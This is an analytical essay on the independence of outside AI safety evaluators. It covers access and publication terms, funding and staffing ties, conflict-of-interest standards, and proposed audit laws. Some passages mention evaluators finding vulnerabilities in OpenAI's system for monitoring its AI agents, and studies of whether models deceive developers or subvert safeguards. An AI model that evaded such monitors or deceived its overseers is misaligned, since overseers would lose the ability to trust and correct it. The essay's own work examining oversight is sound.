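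A developer that grants access often also supplies the test conditions. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the model's unedited reasoning and a guide for outside assessors on setting up OpenAI's own harness. Such a guide is useful because an evaluator who sets up the software badly will underestimate the model. But if every evaluator follows it, they all adopt the developer's choices, and their results may agree only because they used the same guide.

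Access also determines which questions an evaluator can ask. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines outside assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to "claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations". Checking specific claims makes it clear what the evaluator has examined. But if Heron's developer claims only that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, an evaluator can confirm the figure without learning that users can get round the filter by retrying. If outside evaluation comes to mean checking claims, companies will partly control what evaluators look for through the claims they choose to make.

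*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the authority to design a test from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. In a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation, but there is no record that they ran any models. The paper also examines twelve African evaluation projects and finds that evaluators who designed their own tests without controlling these resources were at most partially independent.

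That finding partly follows from their definition, which counts an evaluator as independent only if it can continue its work without a supplier's approval. But the distinction helps explain how access could shape a standard. An evaluator may be free to choose ten attempts but report on only one because the access the developer granted ends on Friday. Adan and colleagues also cite earlier work arguing that researchers who depend on industry's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. This can happen without any threat from the company, because evaluators know it can invite someone else next time.

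### Permission to publish

METR conducted its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, so it did not regard this work as auditing. By June 2026 METR could publish a detailed report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it first, a condition METR disclosed at the top of the report.

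The power to approve reports before publication gives a company influence over evaluation methods as well as conclusions. Suppose evaluators complete 10 evaluations with one attempt per task and 10 with ten attempts per task. They find a serious problem in 2 of the one-attempt evaluations and 8 of the ten-attempt evaluations. If companies block half of the reports of serious problems, 9 reports using one attempt and 6 using ten attempts will be published. A newcomer will see one attempt per task used in 60% of the published reports, although evaluators used the two methods equally often.

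Companies have secrets that evaluators could reveal by accident. A report on whether a model can help make biological weapons might contain instructions that a terrorist could use, and details about training could help a rival. An evaluator who refused every restriction on publishing would probably see very little. The terms of the restrictions therefore matter, and so does whether readers can tell that the restrictions affected the report.

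### Staff who move between companies and evaluators

People who have built AI models often make good evaluators because they know where to look for problems. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework for auditing AI developers had 47 co-authors and defined four levels of assurance. If auditors adopt the framework, a former OpenAI employee will have helped define what a thorough audit is.

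People with similar careers may consider the same things normal. Someone who has only seen companies give a model one attempt at a task may not think to ask for ten, while an evaluator from aviation or medicine might ask right away. Similar careers don't make the framework lenient, though. A former employee may know which excuses to reject, and some of OpenAI's harshest critics used to work there.

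Evaluators also help write the rules that govern their work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes how METR continued to help companies develop their safety frameworks. It also describes how METR staff contributed to the AEF-1 conditions for outside evaluations and to STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose about their own evaluations. METR knows a great deal about both subjects, but an evaluator who finds a flaw in a framework she helped write has to criticise her own work as well as the company's.

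### The 2026 agreements

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic started giving outside evaluators much deeper access, though their terms differed considerably. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several vulnerabilities and that OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the fixes.

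The public saw only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any removals, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything.

Anthropic announced a different arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the second tier see less but, like those in the first, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is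 reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The most fully described terms are those for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Agreement | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
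|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | One monitoring system, through code, documents and some technical staff, with OpenAI employees accompanying them on site | A broad summary; OpenAI may redact it, and the evaluators may not disclose the redactions themselves |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Risks, incidents and company practices, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its own findings; Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say whether it thinks they were justified |
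| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert safeguards, for selected models and periods, with approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Of the other three assessors, METR will examine bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

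Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but if contractors and independent assessors have the same title, readers will find it harder to know what an independent assessment means.

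Redactions do the least harm when readers know about them. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR disclosed that it had seen five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report. It also tried to mark the conclusions that relied on private evidence, so that readers would know when they had to trust METR's word.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes evaluators of the most advanced models need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Anthropic's lowest tier may not meet these criteria, since SecureBio doesn't yet have that freedom to publish. Anthropic may reasonably want to start small, and it has said it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after the review.

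Anthropic also compared its plan to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. The two arrangements are more alike in the access they give evaluators than in the authority evaluators have. A bank cannot choose a friendlier examiner, and its examiners have the legal power to order changes to its practices. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, though it can publish its findings, which bank examiners usually keep confidential.

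### The dispute over employee-like access

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argued that the November terms gave them much less. She told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes her criticism and OpenAI's response.

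OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they learn informally. It added that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and help establish best practices. This is a fair description of a new field, but the terms OpenAI chose for its own evaluators may become the model for everyone else. If another evaluator later asks to read Slack, a developer can point out that four respected organisations worked without that access.

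Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Caution is reasonable because an employee can be mistaken or repeat a rumour. But if an engineer at Heron's developer told an evaluator that her managers had dropped a ten-attempt test after seeing the results, the evaluator would learn why the one-attempt rule survived, which is often the hardest part of capture to establish, and under similar terms might be unable to publish it.

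A developer's Slack messages would probably be the closest equivalent to the memos that revealed the tobacco companies' motives. They would also contain private conversations and trade secrets, so an evaluator might settle for searching particular channels under supervision. Without any access to the messages, an evaluator can assess how well a test works but will struggle to find out why the company chose it.

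The evaluators had reasons to accept less than they wanted. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI had also agreed not to withhold information just because it was unfavourable. METR and Redwood said their summer pilot was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring system fully transparent to the public, as UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports. They wanted to test deep access, and they expected later evaluations to be more open.

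Experience partly supports this strategy. METR had no right to disclose its findings on GPT-4, but it can now publish its findings on Anthropic without a veto. The change took some bargaining. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published a proposal for private staff interviews and timely publication.

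OpenAI's narrower terms came a month after Anthropic agreed to broader ones, so accepting modest terms doesn't guarantee better ones from the next company. But future evaluators can now ask for the terms Anthropic accepted. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before getting deeper access, and OpenAI may want to build trust in the same way. If OpenAI's assessors still lack access to messages and most employees after several successful evaluations, the need to build trust will be a much weaker explanation.

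### How favouritism could spread through a market

An evaluator that favoured one company could affect the structure of the market as well as the leaderboard. Dave and colleagues say the effect of evaluator independence on market structure is hard to study with real companies. The rules of their simulated market make it possible to trace the effects of favouritism.

Each simulated month, an evaluator publishes scores, customers compare developers, and investors put more money into those with high scores. The developers then divide their budgets among improving their models' abilities, making the models safer and making a better product. A published score is the highest result so far, so it never falls.

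Suppose an evaluator overrates an AI model called Heron by five points in one month. The inflated score attracts customers and investment, which can pay for real improvements. Once Heron is five points better, the score is accurate, and an honest tester who checks it will find nothing wrong. The developer can therefore keep the higher score even if every later test is fair, along with the customers it gained through the evaluator's favour.

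Customers in the simulation can also correct the mistake, because their satisfaction depends on what the model can actually do, and some will leave if it disappoints them. The market share Heron's developer would gain depends on how much customers trust the leaderboard and how costly it is to switch. The developer's spending on safety could rise because it has more money, or fall because it puts its money into staying ahead instead.

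The researchers had to choose these features of the market themselves, and they describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not to predict what real companies will do. Running it hundreds of times would measure the consequences of their assumptions more precisely, but it wouldn't test whether the assumptions are right. Testing them would require studying how real customers and investors responded when an evaluator corrected an inflated score.

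### Bak-Coleman's map of ties

An evaluator that takes no money from the companies it tests needs funding from elsewhere. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has been collecting data on links between AI companies, charities and academia, argues that the main alternative isn't independent either. In November 2026 he published a map of these links for members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators.

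Bak-Coleman gives Rajiv Dattani and Page Hedley as examples. Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI, a university research centre and a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors had paid for the organisations that judged the companies' environmental record.

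METR's test for conflicts of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would have materially less trust in an assessment. Many people would probably want to know if an evaluator's largest donor held shares in the company under review. An evaluator can pass the test only if it discloses such links, and even honest work will do little good if the public doesn't believe it.

The map is much weaker evidence that the ties changed a result. Bak-Coleman doesn't compare the evaluators' findings with those of less connected testers, or identify a rule that the ties weakened. Twelve organisations can form 66 pairs, so if any two organisations in a small field have a one-in-five chance of sharing an adviser, donor or former employer, about 13 pairs will be connected without anybody planning it. Bak-Coleman also says that the map is not exhaustive, that he used AI extensively to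 make it, and that he would welcome corrections.

The size and terms of a connection matter too. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of about $22.7 million from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and one of $70,000 in March 2025. Losing the first would hurt Epoch far more than losing the second. A donor also has less influence through a grant it can't withdraw after an unwelcome finding than through one it must renew every year, although an evaluator that hopes for another grant may still want to please the donor.

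Bak-Coleman anticipated the reply that some billionaires had moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees had sold theirs. He answers that his argument is about the structure and how the public sees it, regardless of individuals' intentions. METR's refusal of donations from AI company employees is a more substantial answer, because it removes one of the financial links. But the rule, as worded on METR's donation page, doesn't mention outside investors in AI companies, who may gain just as much from a favourable result.

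Some of the evaluators' behaviour suggests that their ties to the companies have not made them serve the companies' interests. Several asked for stronger rights than the companies had offered, and the open letter opposed the kind of commercial relationship that Accenture has with Anthropic. Nonprofits had an interest in that position, because they would benefit from a rule that excluded a large consultancy. Still, evaluators who served the companies would have had little reason to ask for access that could embarrass those companies.

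### Commercial interests and effective altruism

Much of the money on the map comes from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the best ways to do that. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI will soon destroy humanity as "crank claims", so he and these donors disagree about both what evaluators should worry about and who should pay them.

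Some people fear that evaluators serve an ideology, which is a separate concern from whether they serve companies. A donor worried about catastrophe may fund people who share that worry, and they may write tests for biological weapons and rogue AI while neglecting discrimination or fraud. Donors, like companies, can shift a field by choosing which evaluators to support, without anyone altering a result.

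Such a standard could mislead people just as badly as a captured one. Suppose a worried evaluator gives Heron 100 attempts at each task and reports that it almost always succeeds at least once. If Heron's developer bans users after their second failure, the result greatly exaggerates the danger. Readers would learn more from a test with two attempts, and testers who honestly followed the standard would keep repeating the mistake.

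But Heron's developer would gain nothing from the rule and might have to delay a profitable model, so the rule would not count as a captured standard, which must favor a commercial interest. Calling both problems "capture" would hide that they often push in opposite directions. A developer that wants its model to look safe will generally prefer fewer attempts on a dangerous task, while a donor who fears the model will prefer more.

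The two interests can also coincide. A company may welcome a report that its model is dangerously capable because the report makes the model look powerful to customers, or because it could lead to rules that burden smaller rivals. Tests that concentrate on future catastrophes may also draw attention away from harms the company causes today. A donor who owns shares in the company may favour the same test out of both belief and financial interest. To show commercial capture, a critic would need evidence, beyond the donor's beliefs, that the company or its investors promoted the standard, or resisted a better one, because they gained from it.

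## Safeguards for independent testing

An evaluator who hopes for a job with Heron's developer might choose weak prompts to make the imaginary model look safe. Another evaluator, with no ties to anyone, might still report only 10% because the shared rule allows one attempt at each dangerous task. Removing the first evaluator's motive would not change that rule. Most proposed safeguards for AI testing, and most of the new laws, deal with motives.

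### Conflict-of-interest rules

The AI Evaluator Forum had already published a standard covering independence, AEF-1, when Joe Bak-Coleman mapped its members' ties to AI companies. Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum, dates the standard to 4 December 2025 on its *Governance* page. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in it, and must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

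The AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), adds terms for evaluators who work inside a developer. Under these terms, evaluators should have the same access to systems and data as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and should be able to speak to staff privately. They should keep editorial control and publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited process in which the company may remove only a few kinds of sensitive information. No payment may depend on what they find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also proposes that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

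After Bak-Coleman published his map, people involved with the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, a 19-page document. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it ignored the large literature on conflicts of interest and left gaps that other fields had closed long ago.

AEF-1's question about employment covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation, so someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

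Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One researcher advised OpenAI on AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. The model's system card lists him as a contributor. Another left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. A third was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping METR assess the company in the autumn of 2026.

Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR revealed more than the employment question required. The report was not obviously soft on Anthropic either. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" how much its AI development was speeding up. A conflict of interest evidently doesn't always produce a flattering result, although Anthropic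 was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may have been pleased to hear that it was speeding up.

Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars control of an evaluator by the developer under test but doesn't expressly bar control by that developer's competitors, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter when they write treatment guidelines. They treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing product, and the member may then join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, one of OpenAI's November assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, but the public announcements don't say whether it has any control over the company.

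Longer disclosure periods would exclude few evaluators, because *PNAS* asks authors to report recent ties but doesn't reject them for having any. A ban on people with recent ties would exclude many more. If 60 of the 100 people who can run a difficult biology evaluation have worked for a developer in the past four years, a ban covering that period would leave 40 people to do all the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends mandatory disclosure and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. A short cooling-off period would at least stop an evaluator from negotiating a job with the company she is assessing, without excluding her from the field for years.

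Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop companies from using future access to put pressure on evaluators. Disclosure hardly helps, since nearly every evaluator hopes to be invited back. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection against retaliation, but a company can always give another reason for not inviting someone. A legal right of access would help more, because evaluators would not need the developer's goodwill. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft EU rules that would give evaluators working under the AI Act access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the servers that run it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach.

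If the Forum closed all of these gaps, readers would have more reason to believe its evaluators, but under a one-attempt rule those evaluators would still report 10% for Heron. Two conditions in the letter address this problem. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for "choosing reasonable evaluation methods", and they should let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ from one another's. An evaluator with those rights could give Heron ten attempts and explain why a colleague's one-attempt result was so much lower.

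The bodies that write testing rules could also adopt the heart associations' voting rule. Developers' engineers could argue to a committee that ten attempts would exaggerate the danger, but only members without a stake would decide. The rule might have changed the outcome of the 1980s conference on heart drugs, where a cardiologist with drug-company support led the panel. Its weakness is again the shortage of people without a stake. If only three of fifteen committee members may vote on a technical question, the result will depend heavily on who those three are.

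### Who pays the inspector

Credit-rating agencies are the usual cautionary example of inspectors whose clients are the firms they judge. Agencies such as Moody's rate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors paid for these ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began to charge the issuers, the companies and banks that sell the debt. The advantage of this issuer-pays model is that the public can see the ratings for free. But an issuer can ask several agencies how they would rate a new security and then hire the most generous one.

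Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Many investors had relied on those ratings instead of examining the loans, and regulators had let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities.

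The agencies' methods were also poor. They underestimated how likely house prices were to fall across the whole country at once, and Moody's had rated almost 19,000 securities backed by risky "subprime" loans before it built a model specifically for them. Even an honest analyst using the existing model would have rated many bad securities highly. The fees may help explain why the agencies were slow to improve their models, but changing who paid would not by itself have corrected them. Having investors pay wouldn't have been perfectly safe either, because a fund that may buy only top-rated debt has its own reason to welcome a generous rating on a security that pays well.

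In 2010 the US Senate voted for a scheme in which a board would assign an agency to each new security of this type. The final law required a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not adopt the scheme. Researchers in India tested a similar idea.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution. Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under different rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at some plants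 (back-checks), and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from accurate reports.

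This is unusually good evidence, because the plants that got the new rules were chosen at random. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, since the researchers introduced several together. The plants' response also depended on a regulator that could punish them. An accurate report on Heron would have less effect where no authority can act on it.

The experiment also left the legal pollution limits unchanged, and the technicians measured the same pollutants as the auditors against the same limits. If a limit had been ten times too lenient, the new auditors would have accurately reported that dangerous plants complied with it. Applying the whole Gujarat package to Heron under a one-attempt rule would have a similar effect. A randomly assigned evaluator would report about 10%, the back-check would confirm it, and the developer would have no reason to improve its safeguards. To test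 the rule, the back-checker would have to use a different method from the evaluator's.

The closest proposal for AI is a common fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors who work with a single company would rotate after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie cite as a warning the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts.

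A fund of this kind would remove a developer's power to reward a lenient assessor. But Koivula and Tlaie would also have the fund keep a list of approved evaluation methods, developed with input from industry, academia and nonprofits. Companies could then keep some influence over the methods all assessors use, even if they lost their influence over individual assessors. A list that allowed only one attempt would exclude any assessor who insisted on ten, and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI's planned power to qualify auditors could have the same effect.

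The fund needs some list, because without one it might pay for worthless tests. It could reduce the danger of relying on a list by setting aside a tenth of its budget for assessors who want to test a model in a way that isn't listed. The fund could then use their results to decide when to change the list.

### What the new laws require

Lawmakers have mostly approached the problem by deciding who may call themselves an evaluator. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated requirements. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) review the American laws and bills on IVOs and warn that "momentum is outpacing design". Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they may benefit from wider use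 of evaluations, but heeding their warning would slow the present plans.

| Measure | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator tests against |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | The client, if it wants an evaluation; the state designates the IVOs | Presumably the client | Methods that the IVO documents to earn its designation |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Presumably the client; auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Presumably the client | Registration alone sets no test |
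| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | The developer, which must "retain" an auditor every year from 2028 | Presumably the developer | The law's requirements, including a safety framework that the developer writes |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted pilot) | The state, which may select up to five IVOs | Kalkar and colleagues' summary names no payer | The state's own risk standards |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | The Commerce Department licenses the IVOs that assess developers every six months | Kalkar and colleagues' summary names no payer | Whether the developer is reducing catastrophic risks |
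| White House Accord (voluntary) | Presumably each company | Presumably each company | The company's own controls; the signatories also plan to set standards |

Illinois comes closest to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, since the developer chooses its auditor. The audit will still be useful, because several developers have been accused of breaking their own safety frameworks and an auditor could establish whether they did. But if Heron's developer has written a framework that allows one attempt per task, the auditor can only confirm that it made one attempt, and the law doesn't require her to assess whether one was enough.

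California's approach leaves more room for different methods. An organisation earns designation as an IVO under SB 813 by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, so one IVO could use ten attempts and another could use one. But developers don't have to hire an IVO, and one that wants a certificate to show its customers can pick the IVO whose method suits it, much as an issuer could pick a rating agency. California could limit this by refusing to designate an IVO whose method misses too much, but it would then need its own view of how to test.

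Connecticut has gone furthest in taking standard-setting away from the companies, because the state sets the risk standards for its pilot. Whether this works will depend on where its officials get those standards. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the American bills state that no settled standards exist and rely on existing guidance from governments, international bodies and academics. Companies helped write some of that guidance, so a state's standard can still contain a rule that a developer proposed years earlier.

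The White House Accord is the clearest case of companies keeping control of the standard. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document in September 2026, as NPR reported. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in "an independent external auditor", and to have a board committee oversee both. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work properly. The signatories will also "meet regularly to establish standards", as three companies plan to do through the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The board committee might catch managers who pressure an auditor, but it has little reason to question a rule that all six companies like.

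The Accord has the advantage of applying now, while Illinois's audits start in 2028 and the FRONTIER AI Act may never pass. It also states that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Until that happens, however, a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can end the arrangement without breaking any law.

Kalkar and colleagues want an IVO to verify whether a system meets specified requirements and to leave it to lawmakers to decide which risks need regulation. They argue that this will protect evaluations from the evaluators' own ideologies. It would stop a worried evaluator from giving Heron 100 attempts just to prove a point, but it would also discourage a careful one from saying that the requirement itself is weak. They also propose that each finding list the test conditions and everything the evaluator left out, which would partly make up for this problem. A reader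 of Heron's certificate could then see that it got only one attempt and that nobody tried again after a failure.

Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of having to accept the ones a company has chosen. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up after Enron to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say on the body's standards, which is the most important safeguard against capture, as the SEC's power over FINRA's rules is in finance.

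AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that plans for IVOs let developers choose their own safety auditors, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. If Heron helps someone cause a disaster, the insurer pays, so the insurer wants to know how dangerous Heron is. Unlike others who might commission a test, an insurer loses money if the method is too lenient, so it has a reason to improve the standard as well as to check the evaluator.

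This works best for accidents that are common enough for insurers to learn from and small enough for them to cover. If a policy covers $1 billion and a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the loss and has correspondingly less reason to prevent it. Insurers also compete for customers, and an insurer that has never seen an AI catastrophe may conclude that a cheap, lenient test is good enough. Koivula and Tlaie also see a role for insurers, but warn that such incentives are hard to create because the risks are systemic and global.

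### Protecting the rule itself

Public evaluators can protect a standard because they don't lose clients by being strict. A government institute that gives Heron ten attempts can keep doing so even if every developer complains. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers shared guidance to third-party evaluators. The UK AISI, a member of the network, argues that agreement among the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare.

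Agreement among the institutes could also spread a mistake to all of them. Public institutes depend on developers for access unless the law gives them a right to it, and they struggle to match the salaries developers pay. Their governments have interests too, and a minister who hopes a developer will build a data centre in her country may not welcome a harsh result. Public evaluation is a better safeguard when several governments test independently and publish their disagreements, though a developer then has to give more people access to its models.

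Any public or private body that writes testing rules could also publish the alternatives it rejected. According to *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), NIST suggests that organisations measuring AI risks document how they chose their metrics, include those they "considered but" did not use, and record which risks they will not measure and why. NIST wrote these voluntary suggestions for organisations that use or develop AI systems, but they would suit standards bodies just as well.

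Such a record would help outsiders tell a reasoned choice from a convenient one. Adan and colleagues had this difficulty when they studied joint tests by government institutes. They could not tell from the public documents whether countries that designed tests but didn't run them had lacked the means or had agreed to divide the work, though one sentence of explanation would have been enough.

A company could get around a requirement to publish rejected tests by listing only silly alternatives. A standards committee should therefore publish its critics' rejected proposals as well as its own, with the results of any trials. This takes time and may sometimes be dangerous. If a committee lists the tests it considered for biological weapons risks, an attacker could use the list to find dangers that nobody checks.

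Companies also have secrets that a full explanation would reveal. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic's AI development was speeding up, Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates. In a post quoted by KSL, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made it harder for others to "check METR's work". He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons may be true, but outsiders can't judge them without seeing the details. In such cases, a standards body could give the full record to a few reviewers who have no stake in the companies, and publish the reviewers' names and verdict.

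Running rival methods side by side shows readers how much the choice of method matters, which an explanation alone does not. It also takes fewer runs than it may seem. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. One attempt at each requires 100 runs, while ten attempts at each would require 1,000. An evaluator could instead give Heron one attempt at every task, then pick 20 tasks at random and give it nine more attempts at each, for a total of 280 runs. If Heron has a one-in-ten chance on every task, it will solve about 13 of the 20, and almost certainly between 8 and 18. The one-attempt rule would suggest about two. The sample is too small to settle whether the true figure is above an alarm level of 50%, but it is large enough to show that the rule misses most of what Heron can do.

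Two methods can still share a flaw. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to make sure results reveal much beyond a test's specific settings. If both methods use the same weak prompts, both will underestimate Heron. The rival method should therefore come from someone who didn't help to write the official one. Companies may also quote whichever result they prefer, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3. The organisers can limit confusion by stating in advance which result counts for which purpose.

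A rule with a review date lapses unless its supporters show that it still works, so critics don't have to persuade a committee to reopen a question that most members consider closed. When a rule lapses, a strict one should apply until the committee agrees on a replacement. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes testing could avoid it by stalling until the deadline.

Frequent reviews make results harder to compare over time, and they give the companies with the most staff another chance to lobby. Testers can address the first problem by testing the same few models under both the old and new rules to learn how to convert one set of scores into the other. A fixed review date may also come too late for a technology that changes this fast. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The same idea would work for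 rules. A committee that allowed only one attempt because extra attempts were expensive could agree to reconsider that limit once the price of running a model had halved.

Careful comparison and consultation could take six months, but a new kind of attack may need a test next week. A committee could adopt an emergency rule at once, set it to expire soon, and do the comparison afterwards. This would be risky if the companies always supplied the emergency rule, because people get used to temporary rules and stop looking for better ones.

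All of these measures need someone willing to look for faults. Academics rarely build a career on checking other people's test conditions, and a company has little reason to pay for criticism of a rule that suits it. A public funder could pay critics to challenge a standard, for example by finding a model that passes the official test but fails a more informative one. Critics paid for each fault they find will be tempted to exaggerate, so the funder should pay them a fixed fee and let the committee publish a reply.

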